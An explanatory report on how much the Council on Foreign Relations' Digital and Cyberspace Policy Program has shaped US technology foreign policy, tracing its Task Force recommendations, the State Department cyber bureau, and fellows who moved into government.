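# The influence of the Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on US technology foreign policy

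## The program and the ways it can reach policymakers

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is part of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank based in New York. Its fellows study cyber conflict, internet governance, artificial intelligence (AI) and the technological competition between the United States and China, and they offer recommendations to US policymakers. Adam Segal, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, directs the program. From April 2023 to June 2024 he served in the State Department, where he led the development of its international cyberspace strategy.

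The program's influence on policy is harder to show than careers like that suggest, partly because CFR is several organizations in one, and outsiders tend to credit the whole with the work of any part.

### CFR and its parts

CFR, founded in 1921, is primarily a membership organization, according to *About CFR*, but it also runs a think tank, produces teaching materials and publishes. CFR's *2026 Annual Report* lists 5,519 members as of June 2026, including government officials, business executives, scholars, journalists and lawyers. The board elects new members twice a year, and a candidate needs a nominating letter from a current member and three or four supporting letters. Meetings are a large part of what members get for their dues. CFR holds close to a thousand events a year, and serving officials speak at them. In the twelve months to June 2026, it held nineteen events with Trump administration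 officials and hosted seventeen members of Congress.

The cyber program is part of CFR's think tank, the David Rockefeller Studies Program, which employs the fellows. CFR has also published the magazine *Foreign Affairs* since 1922, and its circulation is now 222,000.

CFR takes no institutional positions on policy. *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, a panel's 2022 report, states this rule at the front, and adds that CFR has no affiliation with the US government and that authors alone are responsible for what they publish. For anyone tracing influence, this means there is no CFR position on data privacy or export controls for a government to adopt. When a news story credits "the Council on Foreign Relations" with a proposal, the proposal came from a fellow, a panel or someone who wrote for the magazine.

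### The program's history, staff and money

CFR's page for the program gives no founding date, and CFR's *Timeline* of its first century includes podcasts and fellowships but not the program. The program was running by October 2014, when CFR started a blog, *Net Politics*, and named Segal as the program's director in the launch notice, *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*. The previous year, he had directed the panel that wrote "Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet" (the 2013 report). Segal's opening post questioned describing arguments over internet governance as a "digital cold war", since many states moved between the two camps from one issue to the next.

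The program then launched Cyber Briefs, a series of short memos with concrete recommendations, originally planned for every two months. Henry Farrell, an outside contributor and political scientist then at George Washington University, wrote the first, according to Segal's announcement *Launch of the Cyber Brief Series*. Farrell examined how the United States had struggled to win other countries over to an open, lightly governed internet after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and ended with three recommendations to the government. The program also drew on people with government experience, including Robert Knake, who had been director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council until 2015, according to Segal's notice *Robert Knake Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*.

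The program also publishes the Cyber Operations Tracker, a public database of state-sponsored cyber operations. Kat Duffy, who had advised companies and governments on technology and human rights, took on updating it when she joined, as CFR reported in *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow*. Fellows also hold roundtables and private briefings, which leave much less of a record than blog posts.

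By mid-2026 CFR listed four experts on the program's page, *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*: Segal, Duffy, Jim Baker (senior fellow for strategic competition) and Tony Oweke (research fellow for AI). Baker and Oweke had joined within the past year. According to CFR, the program's main subjects now include AI governance, threats to critical infrastructure, relations between governments and technology companies, and the fragmentation of the global internet into national or regional parts with different rules, filters and suppliers. *Council on Foreign Relations*, a directory entry in the DISARM Framework, an open-source project on disinformation, preserves an older self-description in which the program was concerned with keeping the global internet "open, secure, and resilient". The change in wording closely follows the change in the reports. The 2013 panel set out to defend an open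 internet, and the 2022 panel subtitled its report "Foreign Policy for a Fragmented Internet".

Duffy also directs the LEAD AI Program, which CFR launched in its 2026 fiscal year to bring executives, officials and civil-society leaders together around uses of AI that strengthen democratic principles. But much of CFR's work on AI happens outside the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. Vinh Nguyen joined that year as senior fellow for AI, and Chris McGuire as senior fellow for China and emerging technology. Neither is on the program's list.

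CFR names no funders on the program's page, and the figures in its annual reports cover the whole institution. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists an endowment of just under $670 million. The annual fund raised a record $12.4 million in fiscal 2026, and more than a hundred companies belong to the corporate program, paying $50,000 to $100,000 a year. CFR describes these dues as unrestricted, so outsiders cannot tell whether a technology company's dues support the cyber program. Companies paying the lowest rate get one hour-long briefing from a fellow, and those paying the highest get four. These briefings give companies access to fellows, but they are not evidence that a sponsor has ever shaped a paper. Hartley Rogers gave $10 million specifically for geoeconomics, congressional outreach and the Task Force Program, so that gift helps fund CFR's efforts to reach government.

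### How a Task Force works

An Independent Task Force is a panel that CFR convenes to write a consensus report on a foreign policy question. The first report, on nuclear proliferation, appeared in 1995, and the 2022 cyber report was the 80th.

CFR first has to decide that a subject is suitable. Its standard text in an older report, *In the Wake of War*, sets two conditions: an issue of critical importance has emerged, and a diverse, bipartisan group looks able to reach a meaningful consensus on it. The second condition favors subjects on which much of Washington could already agree, and a panel on such a subject will often recommend what others are recommending too.

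Under the rules CFR printed in the 2022 report, panel members should have varied backgrounds and perspectives, but the rules do not specify who chooses them. The panel that produced that report had twenty-five members, including its two chairs, Nathaniel Fick and Jami Miscik, who both sat on CFR's board at the time. Two members came from Google, and one each from Salesforce, Cloudflare and Northrop Grumman. Others came from venture capital firms and universities, among them the political scientist Joseph Nye of Harvard. All took part as individuals, so the two Google employees' endorsement of the report did not count as Google's. Observers may join the discussions, but CFR does not ask them to sign the report.

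The panel then deliberates in private, normally over several months. During that time it hears from outsiders, including serving government officials. General Paul Nakasone, who then ran both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, spoke to the 2022 panel. Its leaders also met Jen Easterly, then head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and Chris Inglis, then the national cyber director. Ideas can pass both ways in these conversations, so a recommendation that later appears in policy may have originated with either the panel or the officials.

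A project director on CFR's staff usually writes Task Force reports. Knake began as project director for the 2022 report but left to return to government. Richard Haass, then CFR's president, credited Segal in the foreword with directing the Task Force and writing the report. Six members commented extensively on the work.

Finally, members decide whether to endorse the text. CFR asks them to support "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", which leaves them free to disagree with particular findings and recommendations. Members can sign an additional view to qualify or extend the report, or file a dissent if they disagree with it. In 2022, four of the twenty-five members signed additional views: Nye, Guillermo Christensen, Neal Pollard and Amy Zegart. An endorsement therefore doesn't show that a member who later took office favored any particular proposal.

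CFR publishes its reports and also briefs policymakers on them. After a Task Force on economic security reported in November 2025, its team briefed nearly thirty members of Congress from both parties. According to CFR, several of the panel's recommendations then went into draft legislation, including a bill on biomanufacturing.

### Whose work is whose

Jonathan Hillman, another senior fellow, directed the economic security report, though a reader could easily credit it to Segal's team because its subtitle, "Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies", falls within the cyber program's field. Work that Segal did direct can also be wrongly credited to the program. According to CFR's biography *Adam Segal*, he has directed four Task Forces, and one of them, "Chinese Military Power", dates from 2003, more than a decade before the first trace of the program.

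Even a Task Force report that Segal directed is only partly the program's work. CFR sponsors the Task Force, but the panel is solely responsible for the text. The program contributes its staff's labor, which can be large when the director is also the author. The panel is formally separate from CFR, but four members of the 2022 panel (Miscik, Zegart, Nicholas Beim and Will Hurd) were on CFR's board in July 2025.

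*Foreign Affairs* is less closely tied to the program. Michael Froman, CFR's current president, calls the magazine "editorially independent", and its contributors include heads of government with no connection to the cyber program. An essay in the magazine counts as the program's work when one of the program's fellows wrote it. CFR reported that in fiscal 2025 its scholars met with hundreds of congressional offices and scores of executive branch officials, but it did not break the figures down by program, so it is unclear how many of these meetings involved the cyber program.

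### A test for claims of influence

Meetings and testimony are poor evidence of influence. Donald Abelson, a Canadian political scientist who studies think tanks, distinguishes policy outputs, such as publications and testimony, from policy outcomes, which are the decisions officials make. Think tanks count outputs because they are easy to count. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson recalled the head of one Canadian institute telling him that measuring its effect on policy was "virtually impossible", and he contrasted this with the "enormous influence" that American directors often claim when funding is at stake.

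Andrew Rich's *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) gives a reason to start with modest expectations of the program's influence. Rich drew on 135 interviews, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of legislation. He concluded that the influence of American think tanks had not grown in proportion to their number, which rose from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 at the turn of the century. He put much of the blame on ideological marketing, which had undermined experts' credibility with officials. CFR has some protection against this because it takes no positions and collects signatures from both parties. That is a reason to expect officials to listen to CFR, but it does not prove that they did.

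A claim that the program influenced a policy therefore has to face four questions:

1. Did the proposal come before the policy?
2. Does the policy match the proposal in detail, beyond a shared theme?
3. Is there a documented link between them, such as a citation or a shared author?
4. Were others proposing the same thing at the time?

The four questions work best together because each kind of evidence can bias the findings in a different way. Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) compares the methods scholars use to study lobbying in Brussels. One method compares what a group wanted with what it got. This tends to overstate influence, since a government may do what a group wants for its own reasons. Another traces the steps from the group's demands, through its access to officials, to the decision. This tends to understate influence, because lobbying behind closed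 doors leaves gaps in the record, and a researcher may take a lack of documents to mean that the group had no influence. The four questions combine methods, as Dür recommends. Those about timing and detail test how closely the policy matches what the group wanted, the one about a documented link traces how the group's ideas reached the decision, and the one about others checks for rival explanations.

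Dür was writing about lobbies, which are an imperfect comparison for think tanks, but the problem of inferring influence is the same for both. A business lobby can run a public campaign or benefit from officials' fear that its members will invest elsewhere. Think tanks, as Rich defines them, represent no such constituency and depend on the credibility of their research.

Dür also covers a third method, asking well-placed people who has influence. It yields perceptions, and the people asked may have a stake in the answer. For example, Haass was the State Department's director of policy planning when he wrote in the department's journal issue *The Role of Think Tanks in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2002) that the role of think tanks was "among the most important and least appreciated" of the influences on foreign policy. He became president of CFR the next year.

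Rich mentions a case in which the link between a think tank and a policy outcome is well documented. In the 1970s Alice Rivlin, an economist at the Brookings Institution, helped design and establish the Congressional Budget Office, then became its first director. The link is less clear for the Marshall Plan, the American program of aid to Europe after the Second World War. Froman has written that CFR helped develop the blueprints for it, and CFR's own chronicle records that Dean Acheson, William Clayton and George Kennan took part in member meetings on aid to Europe in 1947. But all three held senior posts in the State Department that year and worked on the plan there. Their participation shows that CFR was close to the policy, but not whether the ideas went from CFR to the State Department or the other way.

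The test can miss slow influence. The political scientist John Kingdon, whose work Rich discusses, held that research mostly affects the general climate of ideas in which officials think. A decade of blog posts and roundtables could affect that climate without producing a citation or matching clause. So when a proposal came before a policy and fits it closely, but no document connects them, the program may well have contributed, though how much is unknown.

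## Task Force reports and what became of their recommendations

Task Force reports are the easiest part of this work to check against later policy, because each has a date and a list of proposals. Segal directed three on technology, published in 2013, 2019 and 2022. The 2013 report predates the earliest known record of the program, but many of its proposals reappear in the 2022 report.

### The 2013 report

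John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, and Samuel Palmisano, a former chief executive of IBM, chaired the 2013 panel. Its members included employees of Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and AT&T, and the Markle Foundation helped pay for it. *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet*, the panel's report, argued that the United States had shaped cyberspace for four decades, but "the window for U.S. leadership is now closing". It called for Washington to act with its allies before more governments closed off their parts of the network.

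Segal, in *Defending an Open, Global Internet*, summarized the proposals under four pillars:

- **Alliances:** like-minded governments, companies and nongovernmental groups would agree on common security principles.
- **Trade:** every future trade agreement would aim to protect the flow of data across borders, along with intellectual property and privacy.
- **Governance:** Washington would bring emerging internet powers into the "multi-stakeholder" system, in which engineers, companies, civil society and governments run the internet together.
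- **Security:** industry would lead the defense against cyberattacks.

Stewart Patrick, who ran a different CFR program, counted some ninety recommendations. With that many, a few would probably match later policy by chance. Some were very practical, though, such as appointing the heads of US delegations earlier. Patrick recounted in *The Future of Internet Governance* that most states at a 2012 telecommunications conference in Dubai had voted to give a United Nations agency more authority over the internet. China had prepared for almost three years, while the United States named the head of its delegation only that August.

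Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, reviewed the report for the Internet Governance Project and found it well intentioned but lacking in new ideas. He credited the panel with treating trade, free expression and security as one subject, and with warning Washington not to restrict the internet while criticizing others for doing so. But he objected to the panel's proposal that trade agreements protect both data flows and intellectual property. He argued that this pairing had helped stall earlier talks because many countries did not want American copyright and patent rules, and he would have left intellectual property out of the deals.

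Mueller was harsher on the panel's proposals for internet governance. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, then worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, and this made other governments suspicious of it. The panel proposed more support for ICANN's committee of governments. Mueller objected that this would give states more power over a system the panel wanted to protect from state control. In March 2014, nine months after the report, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up the contract, a much bigger step than the one Mueller had criticized. He left the proposals on alliances and security for the second part of his review.

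Several of the 2013 proposals became policy, but most already had support in Washington. The panel backed a law to help companies and the government share information about cyber threats. At the launch, Segal said the panel wanted something like the bill then before Congress, but with stronger privacy protections. Congress passed an information-sharing law in December 2015. On trade, the agreement with South Korea already had a data provision, and later agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan had strong ones.

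The panel also urged pressure on China over the theft of trade secrets. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support such theft for commercial gain. But the Obama administration had its own reasons to press China, and hacking was already in the news by the report's launch, the day before the two presidents met in California. The agreement didn't last, and in December 2018 US prosecutors charged two hackers with ties to China's Ministry of State Security over a campaign against technology firms.

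### The 2019 and 2022 reports

The 2019 report, "Innovation and National Security", recommended raising federal research and development spending from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year. It also proposed up to $20 billion a year for five years for university research in fields such as AI. Two months later Senator Chuck Schumer proposed spending $100 billion over five years on research in AI and related fields, and in 2020 he and Senator Todd Young put the same sum into a bill, the Endless Frontier Act. The timing and total fit the report's proposal for universities, but people could easily reach a round number like $100 billion independently, so the match is weak evidence of influence unless the senators cited the report or drew on it. Federal research spending did not reach the report's main target of 1.1 percent of GDP in the following years.

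The Council on Foreign Relations published the new report on July 12, 2022, judging from coverage in The Washington Times (2022). Its first finding was that "the era of the global internet is over". The panel concluded that Washington could not stop fragmentation and should preserve what it could among willing partners. Segal (2022), in *From Defending the Open Internet to Confronting the Reality of a Fragmented Cyberspace*, compared the two reports and found similar recommendations but "drastically different expectations on outcomes". Both recommended that the United States gather partners, write trade rules for data and promote norms, meaning non-binding rules of conduct for states.

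The 2022 panel proposed a policy with three pillars, the first of which was a coalition built around trade. In April 2022 the United States and about sixty other countries had signed a declaration supporting an open internet, but it contained no binding commitments, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign. The panel thought access to a large digital market might attract countries that had not been drawn in by a statement of democratic values. Members would not have to be democracies, but their internet rules would have to be transparent and follow the rule of law.

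The panel also proposed a bargain with Europe. Washington would promote privacy principles like those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and European states would stop trying to force companies to store data locally. If Europe refused, the United States could turn to India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea instead.

The second pillar combined pressure on adversaries with a few limits on American operations. The panel had little faith in the existing tools. By 2019 more than fifty indictments had led to only five arrests, and Russia had broken the norms its diplomats had endorsed. In its 2022 report, the panel therefore called norms "more useful in binding friends together than in constraining adversaries". It still wanted Washington to renounce destructive attacks on election systems and the international financial system, and to negotiate with China and Russia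 over nuclear command systems. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command systems may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and if it fears losing its ability to retaliate, it has a reason to launch first.

Joseph Nye thought the panel could have gone further on norms. In his additional view, he pointed out that agreements on nuclear weapons took two to three decades to develop after Hiroshima. He suggested another norm, against attacking the internet's core infrastructure, which adversaries also need.

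The third pillar, on domestic policy, included making digital competition part of the national security strategy, giving internet providers incentives to remove malicious traffic, and training more people in cyber policy.

The report discusses AI mainly as a tool for cyber operations. The panel expected language models to improve phishing emails, which trick people into giving away access, and expected malware to change its form once inside a network. Defenders could use AI to find intruders and vulnerabilities faster. The panel did not predict which side would gain more, but it worried that both would automate decisions, which could cause unintended escalation.

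The report proposed more money for AI research and closer work with allies, including shared facilities with Australia and Britain for testing military AI. It also proposed a cybersecurity competition with Australia, India and Japan, modeled on a 2016 Pentagon contest won by a machine that found and patched software flaws automatically. The panel did not recommend the export controls on advanced chips that the Commerce Department imposed on China three months later, which were among the most important American decisions about AI and China.

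### The cyber bureau

The idea of a cyber bureau in the State Department has a history of more than a decade. In *Internet Governance in an Age of Cyber Insecurity* (2010), Knake argued that the United States had largely stayed out of international talks on governing the internet and was leaving the initiative to countries with different interests. He wanted a White House official to coordinate policy and a new bureau of cyber affairs at the State Department to pursue it abroad. CFR's program on international institutions sponsored the work with a grant from the Robina Foundation, according to the CFR press release *U.S. Must Take Stronger Leadership Role to Protect Interests at Risk*. Knake joined the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program only years later, so the proposal did not originate there.

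The State Department opened a smaller unit in February 2011, according to its *Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues*. Christopher Painter led the unit and coordinated the department's cyber diplomacy. This met part of Knake's aim, but an office has less standing than a bureau, and Painter's post did not require Senate confirmation.

It is less certain whether the 2013 panel asked for a full bureau. Segal wrote in 2022 that both reports called for one, under a Senate-confirmed ambassador. But he described the later report loosely, because the bureau already existed when that report came out and the panel simply welcomed it. Neither his 2013 summary nor the Council's transcript of the 2013 launch mentions a bureau. Segal said at the launch that the panel was "of two minds" about centralizing cyber policy. Negroponte was wary of appointing a "czar" and preferred to build expertise in each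 agency, including the State Department. A bureau would have fitted that preference, so Segal may be right about 2013, but the panel did not make it a main proposal.

In July 2017 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson moved to fold the existing cyber office into the department's economic bureau, and its coordinator would no longer report directly to the secretary, according to Insurance Journal's *Tillerson's State Department Reorganization Sidelines Cybersecurity Unit* (2017). The Brookings Institution's *The department of state needs a cyber coordinator now more than ever* criticized the move, arguing that the economic bureau often missed security information, while a coordinator reporting to the secretary could see both the economic and security sides. David Fidler of CFR was more skeptical of the office itself. His *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy Requires More than an Office* argued that keeping it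 made sense only if the White House treated cyber diplomacy as a priority, which he thought it did not.

The closure helped the case for a bureau because members of Congress from both parties objected to it. Nextgov's *State Plans to Elevate Cyber Mission, Despite Shuttering Dedicated Office* (2017) reported that Deputy Secretary John Sullivan told a House committee in September 2017 that the department would probably create a Senate-confirmed cyber post. Ed Royce, the committee's Republican chairman, and Eliot Engel, its senior Democrat, wrote a bill to restore and elevate the office. The bill had passed the House by the time Tillerson offered his own plan in February 2018, according to Defense One (2018). His *Secretary Tillerson letter on Bureau for Cyberspace and the Digital Economy* (2018) proposed a bureau under an assistant secretary that would combine cybersecurity with digital economic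 policy.

From then on, the main dispute was over what the bureau should cover and who should supervise it. In June 2019 the department proposed a narrower bureau for cybersecurity and emerging technologies. HSToday reported that it would have had 80 staff and a $20.8 million budget, and would have answered to the under secretary for arms control. A competing bill in Congress would have put security, the digital economy and internet freedom in one office, according to *Cyber Diplomacy*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

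Two commissions that Congress had created also took up the idea in 2020. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted the bureau to report to the under secretary for political affairs or someone more senior, while the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence preferred the arms control under secretary. GAO found that by early 2021 the secretary of state had approved the narrower bureau, but the department had not created it.

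The Biden administration chose the broader design. ITPro's *US State Department to establish cyber bureau* reported that its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy would cover cybersecurity, international digital policy and digital freedom, which closely match the subjects in the 2019 bill. The bureau opened in April 2022, three months before the 2022 report. When the report came out, President Biden had already nominated Nathaniel Fick, the panel's co-chair, to lead the bureau, according to The Record's *U.S. diplomacy must adapt to cyberspace's new realities*.

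Knake's proposal long predates the bureau, so CFR can fairly claim to have published the idea early. The bureau's design is closer to the work of Congress, and the 2022 panel itself noted bipartisan support in Congress. Brookings, the two commissions and State Department officials had also argued for senior cyber diplomats. No document shows that any of them took the idea from Knake or the 2013 panel.

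The broad design lasted about three years. In 2025 the department moved the bureau's international security work into a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which reported to the under secretary for arms control. The move revived much of the division of labor the department had proposed in 2019.

### Outcomes of the 2022 recommendations

The executive summary of the 2022 report lists sixteen major recommendations. The table tracks eight proposals specific enough to compare with later decisions. "Already under way" means the government or Congress had started work on the proposal before the panel reported.

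| Recommendation | Position in July 2022 | What followed | Status at the last date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital trade agreement among trusted partners | The Biden administration had begun economic talks in the Indo-Pacific | In October 2023 the United States withdrew support for data-flow proposals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Reversed |
| Federal privacy law compatible with the GDPR | Five states had privacy laws, but there was no comprehensive federal law | A House committee approved a bill in July 2022, and lawmakers drafted another in 2024; neither reached a floor vote | Not adopted |
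| EU-US data transfers | The two sides had announced a deal in principle in March 2022 | Biden signed an executive order in October 2022, and the EU approved the arrangement in July 2023 | Already under way, then completed |
| International cybercrime center | Police forces built a new coalition for each major operation | A narrower ransomware task force, led by Australia, began work in January 2023 | Not adopted |
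| Budget line for cyber aid | The panel asked Congress to add one | The defense act for fiscal 2024, signed in December 2023, authorized a dedicated State Department fund | Adopted |
| Semiconductor and research funding | Both houses had passed versions of a bill | Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 | Already under way, then completed |
| Limits on cyber operations against nuclear command systems | The panel proposed talks with China and Russia | In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but set no limits on cyber operations | Not adopted |
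| Cyber training for diplomats | The cyber bureau was three months old | The department set out to place a trained cyber officer in every embassy by the end of 2024 | Adopted in part |

The reversal on trade undermined a central part of the panel's plan, which relied on market access to hold the coalition together. US trade officials said they needed to leave room for Congress to debate how to regulate large technology companies. The panel had warned that unresolved domestic debates would weaken American leadership on digital trade, and this one did. The Trump administration later took up data flows again in bilateral deals, including one with Malaysia in October 2025. But bilateral commitments fall far short of the regional bloc the panel wanted, which it hoped would be large enough to attract India and Indonesia.

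There is little reason to credit the panel for the semiconductor money. Its figure of $50 billion came from the legislation it was urging Congress to pass, and Biden signed the final act less than a month after the report appeared. There is also little reason to credit it for the data agreement with Europe. Negotiators had settled the outline in March, including a court where Europeans could challenge American surveillance, and the panel asked them to finish.

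Besides a cyber officer in each embassy, the panel wanted every Foreign Service officer to spend time on digital issues and career diplomats to serve in a technology post before becoming ambassadors. The military already required experience across the services for promotion, and the panel wanted the State Department to adopt a similar requirement. The embassy program trained specialists but did not make technology experience a condition of promotion for other diplomats.

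The cyber aid fund is the most likely case of influence. The panel had asked Congress to consolidate the department's foreign assistance funding and add a budget line for cyber capacity building, which means helping other countries defend their networks and investigate attacks. Seventeen months later Congress authorized a fund for much the same purpose, although an authorization does not itself provide money. Fick had endorsed the proposal as a panel chair, but by then he was running the new bureau that stood to benefit and would have had good reason to want such a fund anyway.

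## People who moved between the program and the government

Fick was one of four people who went from the 2022 Task Force into government around the time its report came out. Robert Knake, its first project director, and Camille Stewart, one of its members, took White House posts in 2022, and Segal joined the cyber bureau the following year. Of the four, only Segal and Knake had worked for the program.

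### Nathaniel Fick at the cyber bureau

Fick came to the Task Force from CFR's board, after a career mostly in the military and business. He had been a Marine infantry officer and led the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Nathaniel C. Fick* (2024), he ran the cybersecurity company Endgame from 2012 until Elastic bought it in 2019, then led Elastic's information security business.

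The White House's *Nominations and Withdrawals Sent to the Senate* (2022) shows that Fick's nomination as ambassador reached the Senate on June 7, 2022. The report came out five weeks later, so its publication cannot have won him the post. At the launch, Fick said he was "a little bit limited in my substantive participation", and the Council on Foreign Relations transcript shows that he thanked the people who had worked on the report and left the discussion to others. His months on the panel may have helped his candidacy, but no document shows that they did.

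Three weeks later, Fick (2022), in *Opening Statement for Nathaniel Fick*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that norms were "more effective in binding together our allies than they are in dissuading our adversaries", which repeats one of the panel's findings almost word for word. The rest of his testimony drew less on the panel's report. He supported the free flow of data and the multi-stakeholder system, both long-standing American positions, and left out the panel's main finding that the era of the global internet was over. He also described a contest between a democratic future and an authoritarian one, whereas the panel had avoided making democracy the test for joining its coalition. He listed the Marines, the Center for a New American Security and his company among his qualifications, but not CFR.

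The Senate unanimously confirmed Fick on September 15, according to The Hill's *Senate confirms first-ever cyber ambassador*. Senator Angus King, who like Fick is from Maine, had introduced him at the hearing. King had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had recommended the bureau, as Reddick (2022) noted in *Senate confirms Fick as first US cyber ambassador*. The CFR report did affect what people expected of the new ambassador. Experts told Axios, in *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor*, that they were eager to see what he would do about internet freedom after co-leading a report that had declared the global internet over.

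In office, Fick expanded the training meant to give every embassy a cyber officer. Segal told the radio host Tom Temin in 2024 that the officers were existing diplomats taking on new duties rather than filling new positions. Temin suggested this might mean 250 people. Segal, speaking from memory, said the target was the end of 2025, a year later than the department's earlier date.

The bureau also worked on aid to countries under attack. The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, published in May 2024, lists the main sums:

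- **Costa Rica:** $25 million, after ransomware attacks disrupted health care, tax collection and customs. Part of the effort was a national center to detect and respond to intrusions.
- **Albania:** more than $50 million for civilian and military agencies, after a destructive attack in July 2022 that the US government attributed to Iran.
- **Ukraine:** more than $100 million from the United States, Britain and the European Union together since Russia's full-scale invasion.

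The 2022 panel had called for more aid of this kind, but the attacks are enough to explain most of it. Albania's prime minister asked for help two months before Fick took office, and the FBI, Cyber Command and the civilian cybersecurity agency shared the work. Congress also played a large part. It put money into the new cyber aid fund in its 2024 appropriations, and had already set aside $500 million in the CHIPS and Science Act for the State Department to support secure semiconductor supply chains and telecommunications networks abroad.

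### Adam Segal and the 2024 strategy

Segal led the drafting of the strategy as a senior adviser in the bureau. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, presented it on May 6, 2024, at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. Segal had also written the 2022 report, so comparing the two texts is a good way to see how much of it he could carry into official policy.

The strategy's organizing idea, digital solidarity, is that partners help one another build, secure and govern digital systems. The idea came from outside the Task Force. In a note, the State Department credited Pablo Chavez, whose essay "Toward Digital Solidarity" had appeared in *Lawfare* two weeks before the CFR report.

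The two texts agree closely on who should belong to the coalition, since neither required members to be democracies. Segal told Temin that the department did not see digital solidarity as an alliance or as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states. He named Brazil, India and Indonesia as countries to win over, and the panel had also hoped to attract them. But instead of the market access the panel had proposed, the department offered help with training, cloud services, undersea cables and recovery from attacks.

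Trade policy probably explains much of that change, since the United States reversed its position at the WTO seven months before the strategy was published. The department still supported "trusted" data flows and opposed rules forcing companies to store data locally, but it proposed no new trade agreement. It relied on looser arrangements, such as a forum that certifies companies' privacy practices so that data can move more easily between countries. The panel had mentioned the same forum, but as groundwork for a trade agreement. Like the panel, the department objected to European data localization, but it did not adopt the panel's proposed bargain over privacy rules.

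The State Department adopted none of the panel's proposals for restraint in attacking election, financial and nuclear command systems. It instead promised to work on norms that all UN members had already endorsed, and proposed a permanent UN forum for putting them into practice. The department does not run military cyber operations, so it was poorly placed to promise restraint on the Pentagon's behalf.

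The department shared the panel's doubts about whether norms could restrain adversaries, writing that norms "are not self-enforcing". It wanted more governments to publicly blame attackers. Twenty-seven countries had pledged in 2019 to cooperate in holding states accountable, and thirty-nine were willing to do so publicly by July 2021, when allies condemned China's role in a breach of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. On cybercrime, the department backed an existing group of nearly sixty countries working against ransomware, whereas the panel had wanted a permanent international center with its own analysts and planners.

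The strategy covers AI much more than the 2022 report did. Between the two, OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments began negotiating over AI itself. In May 2024 the department cited a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the Group of Seven industrial democracies had issued in October 2023. It also cited the declaration that the United States and twenty-seven other countries had signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and an agreement between the American and British AI safety institutes to cooperate on measuring risks. The department was also gathering support for a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These initiatives owed little to the CFR report, which contained little about governing AI.

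The two texts differ most plainly on the open internet. The panel had concluded that American policies promoting an open, global internet had failed, while the department repeatedly promoted an "open, interoperable, secure, and reliable Internet". The texts differ less in substance than in wording, because Segal had said at the 2022 launch that the panel was not giving up on an open internet and wanted to consolidate it among willing partners. But American diplomats were still arguing for an open internet at the United Nations, and a strategy that declared the cause lost would have undercut them. Segal also had to satisfy other agencies, which he told Temin had played a large part, and he mentioned working closely with the Commerce and Defense Departments.

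In *State Department wants 'digital solidarity' at center of tech diplomacy*, CyberScoop judged that the strategy mostly restated existing American policy. Fick defended it as a positive vision of the internet at a time when authoritarian states were tightening censorship and some European countries were turning to controls on data. CyberScoop also noted a tension between the strategy and a new law intended to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. Advocates of an open internet saw the law as a retreat from American principles, but Fick replied that TikTok was a unique threat to national security. CyberScoop's judgment seems fair, since much of the text describes agreements and aid programs that were already running. If so, Segal influenced the policies themselves much less than how the department arranged and explained them.

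*A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, by Julia Brock of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, was more sympathetic. Brock contrasted solidarity with "digital sovereignty", the more protectionist approach behind rules on where companies may store data. She recommended formal agreements with partners, including one with the European Union on police access to data held by companies. The 2022 panel had suggested the same kind of agreement. But Brock found no concrete steps for dealing with partners whose needs differ, and no clear plan for states that ignore the rules. The second complaint is a little harsh, because the department listed sanctions, law enforcement, diplomatic isolation and cyber operations as possible responses, though it did not explain when it would use each.

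### Knake and Stewart at the White House

Knake had already moved between CFR and the government before the 2022 Task Force. After a CFR fellowship, he spent a year as a senior counselor at the Department of Homeland Security, then moved to the National Security Council in 2011. According to Segal, he worked there on the executive order that led to the government's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing security risks. He joined the program in 2015.

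Rob Knake returned to government in February 2022, while the Task Force was still at work. He became deputy national cyber director for strategy and budget, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022). He oversaw the writing of the National Cybersecurity Strategy day to day, and The Record's *White House cyber official Rob Knake to depart* called him one of its key architects. The strategy, which the Biden administration released in March 2023, aimed to shift the burden of security from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organizations best able to reduce the risk. Knake's last day was June 15, 2023, according to MeriTalk's *ONCD Deputy Director Rob Knake Steps Down*, and the plan for carrying out the strategy was still unfinished.

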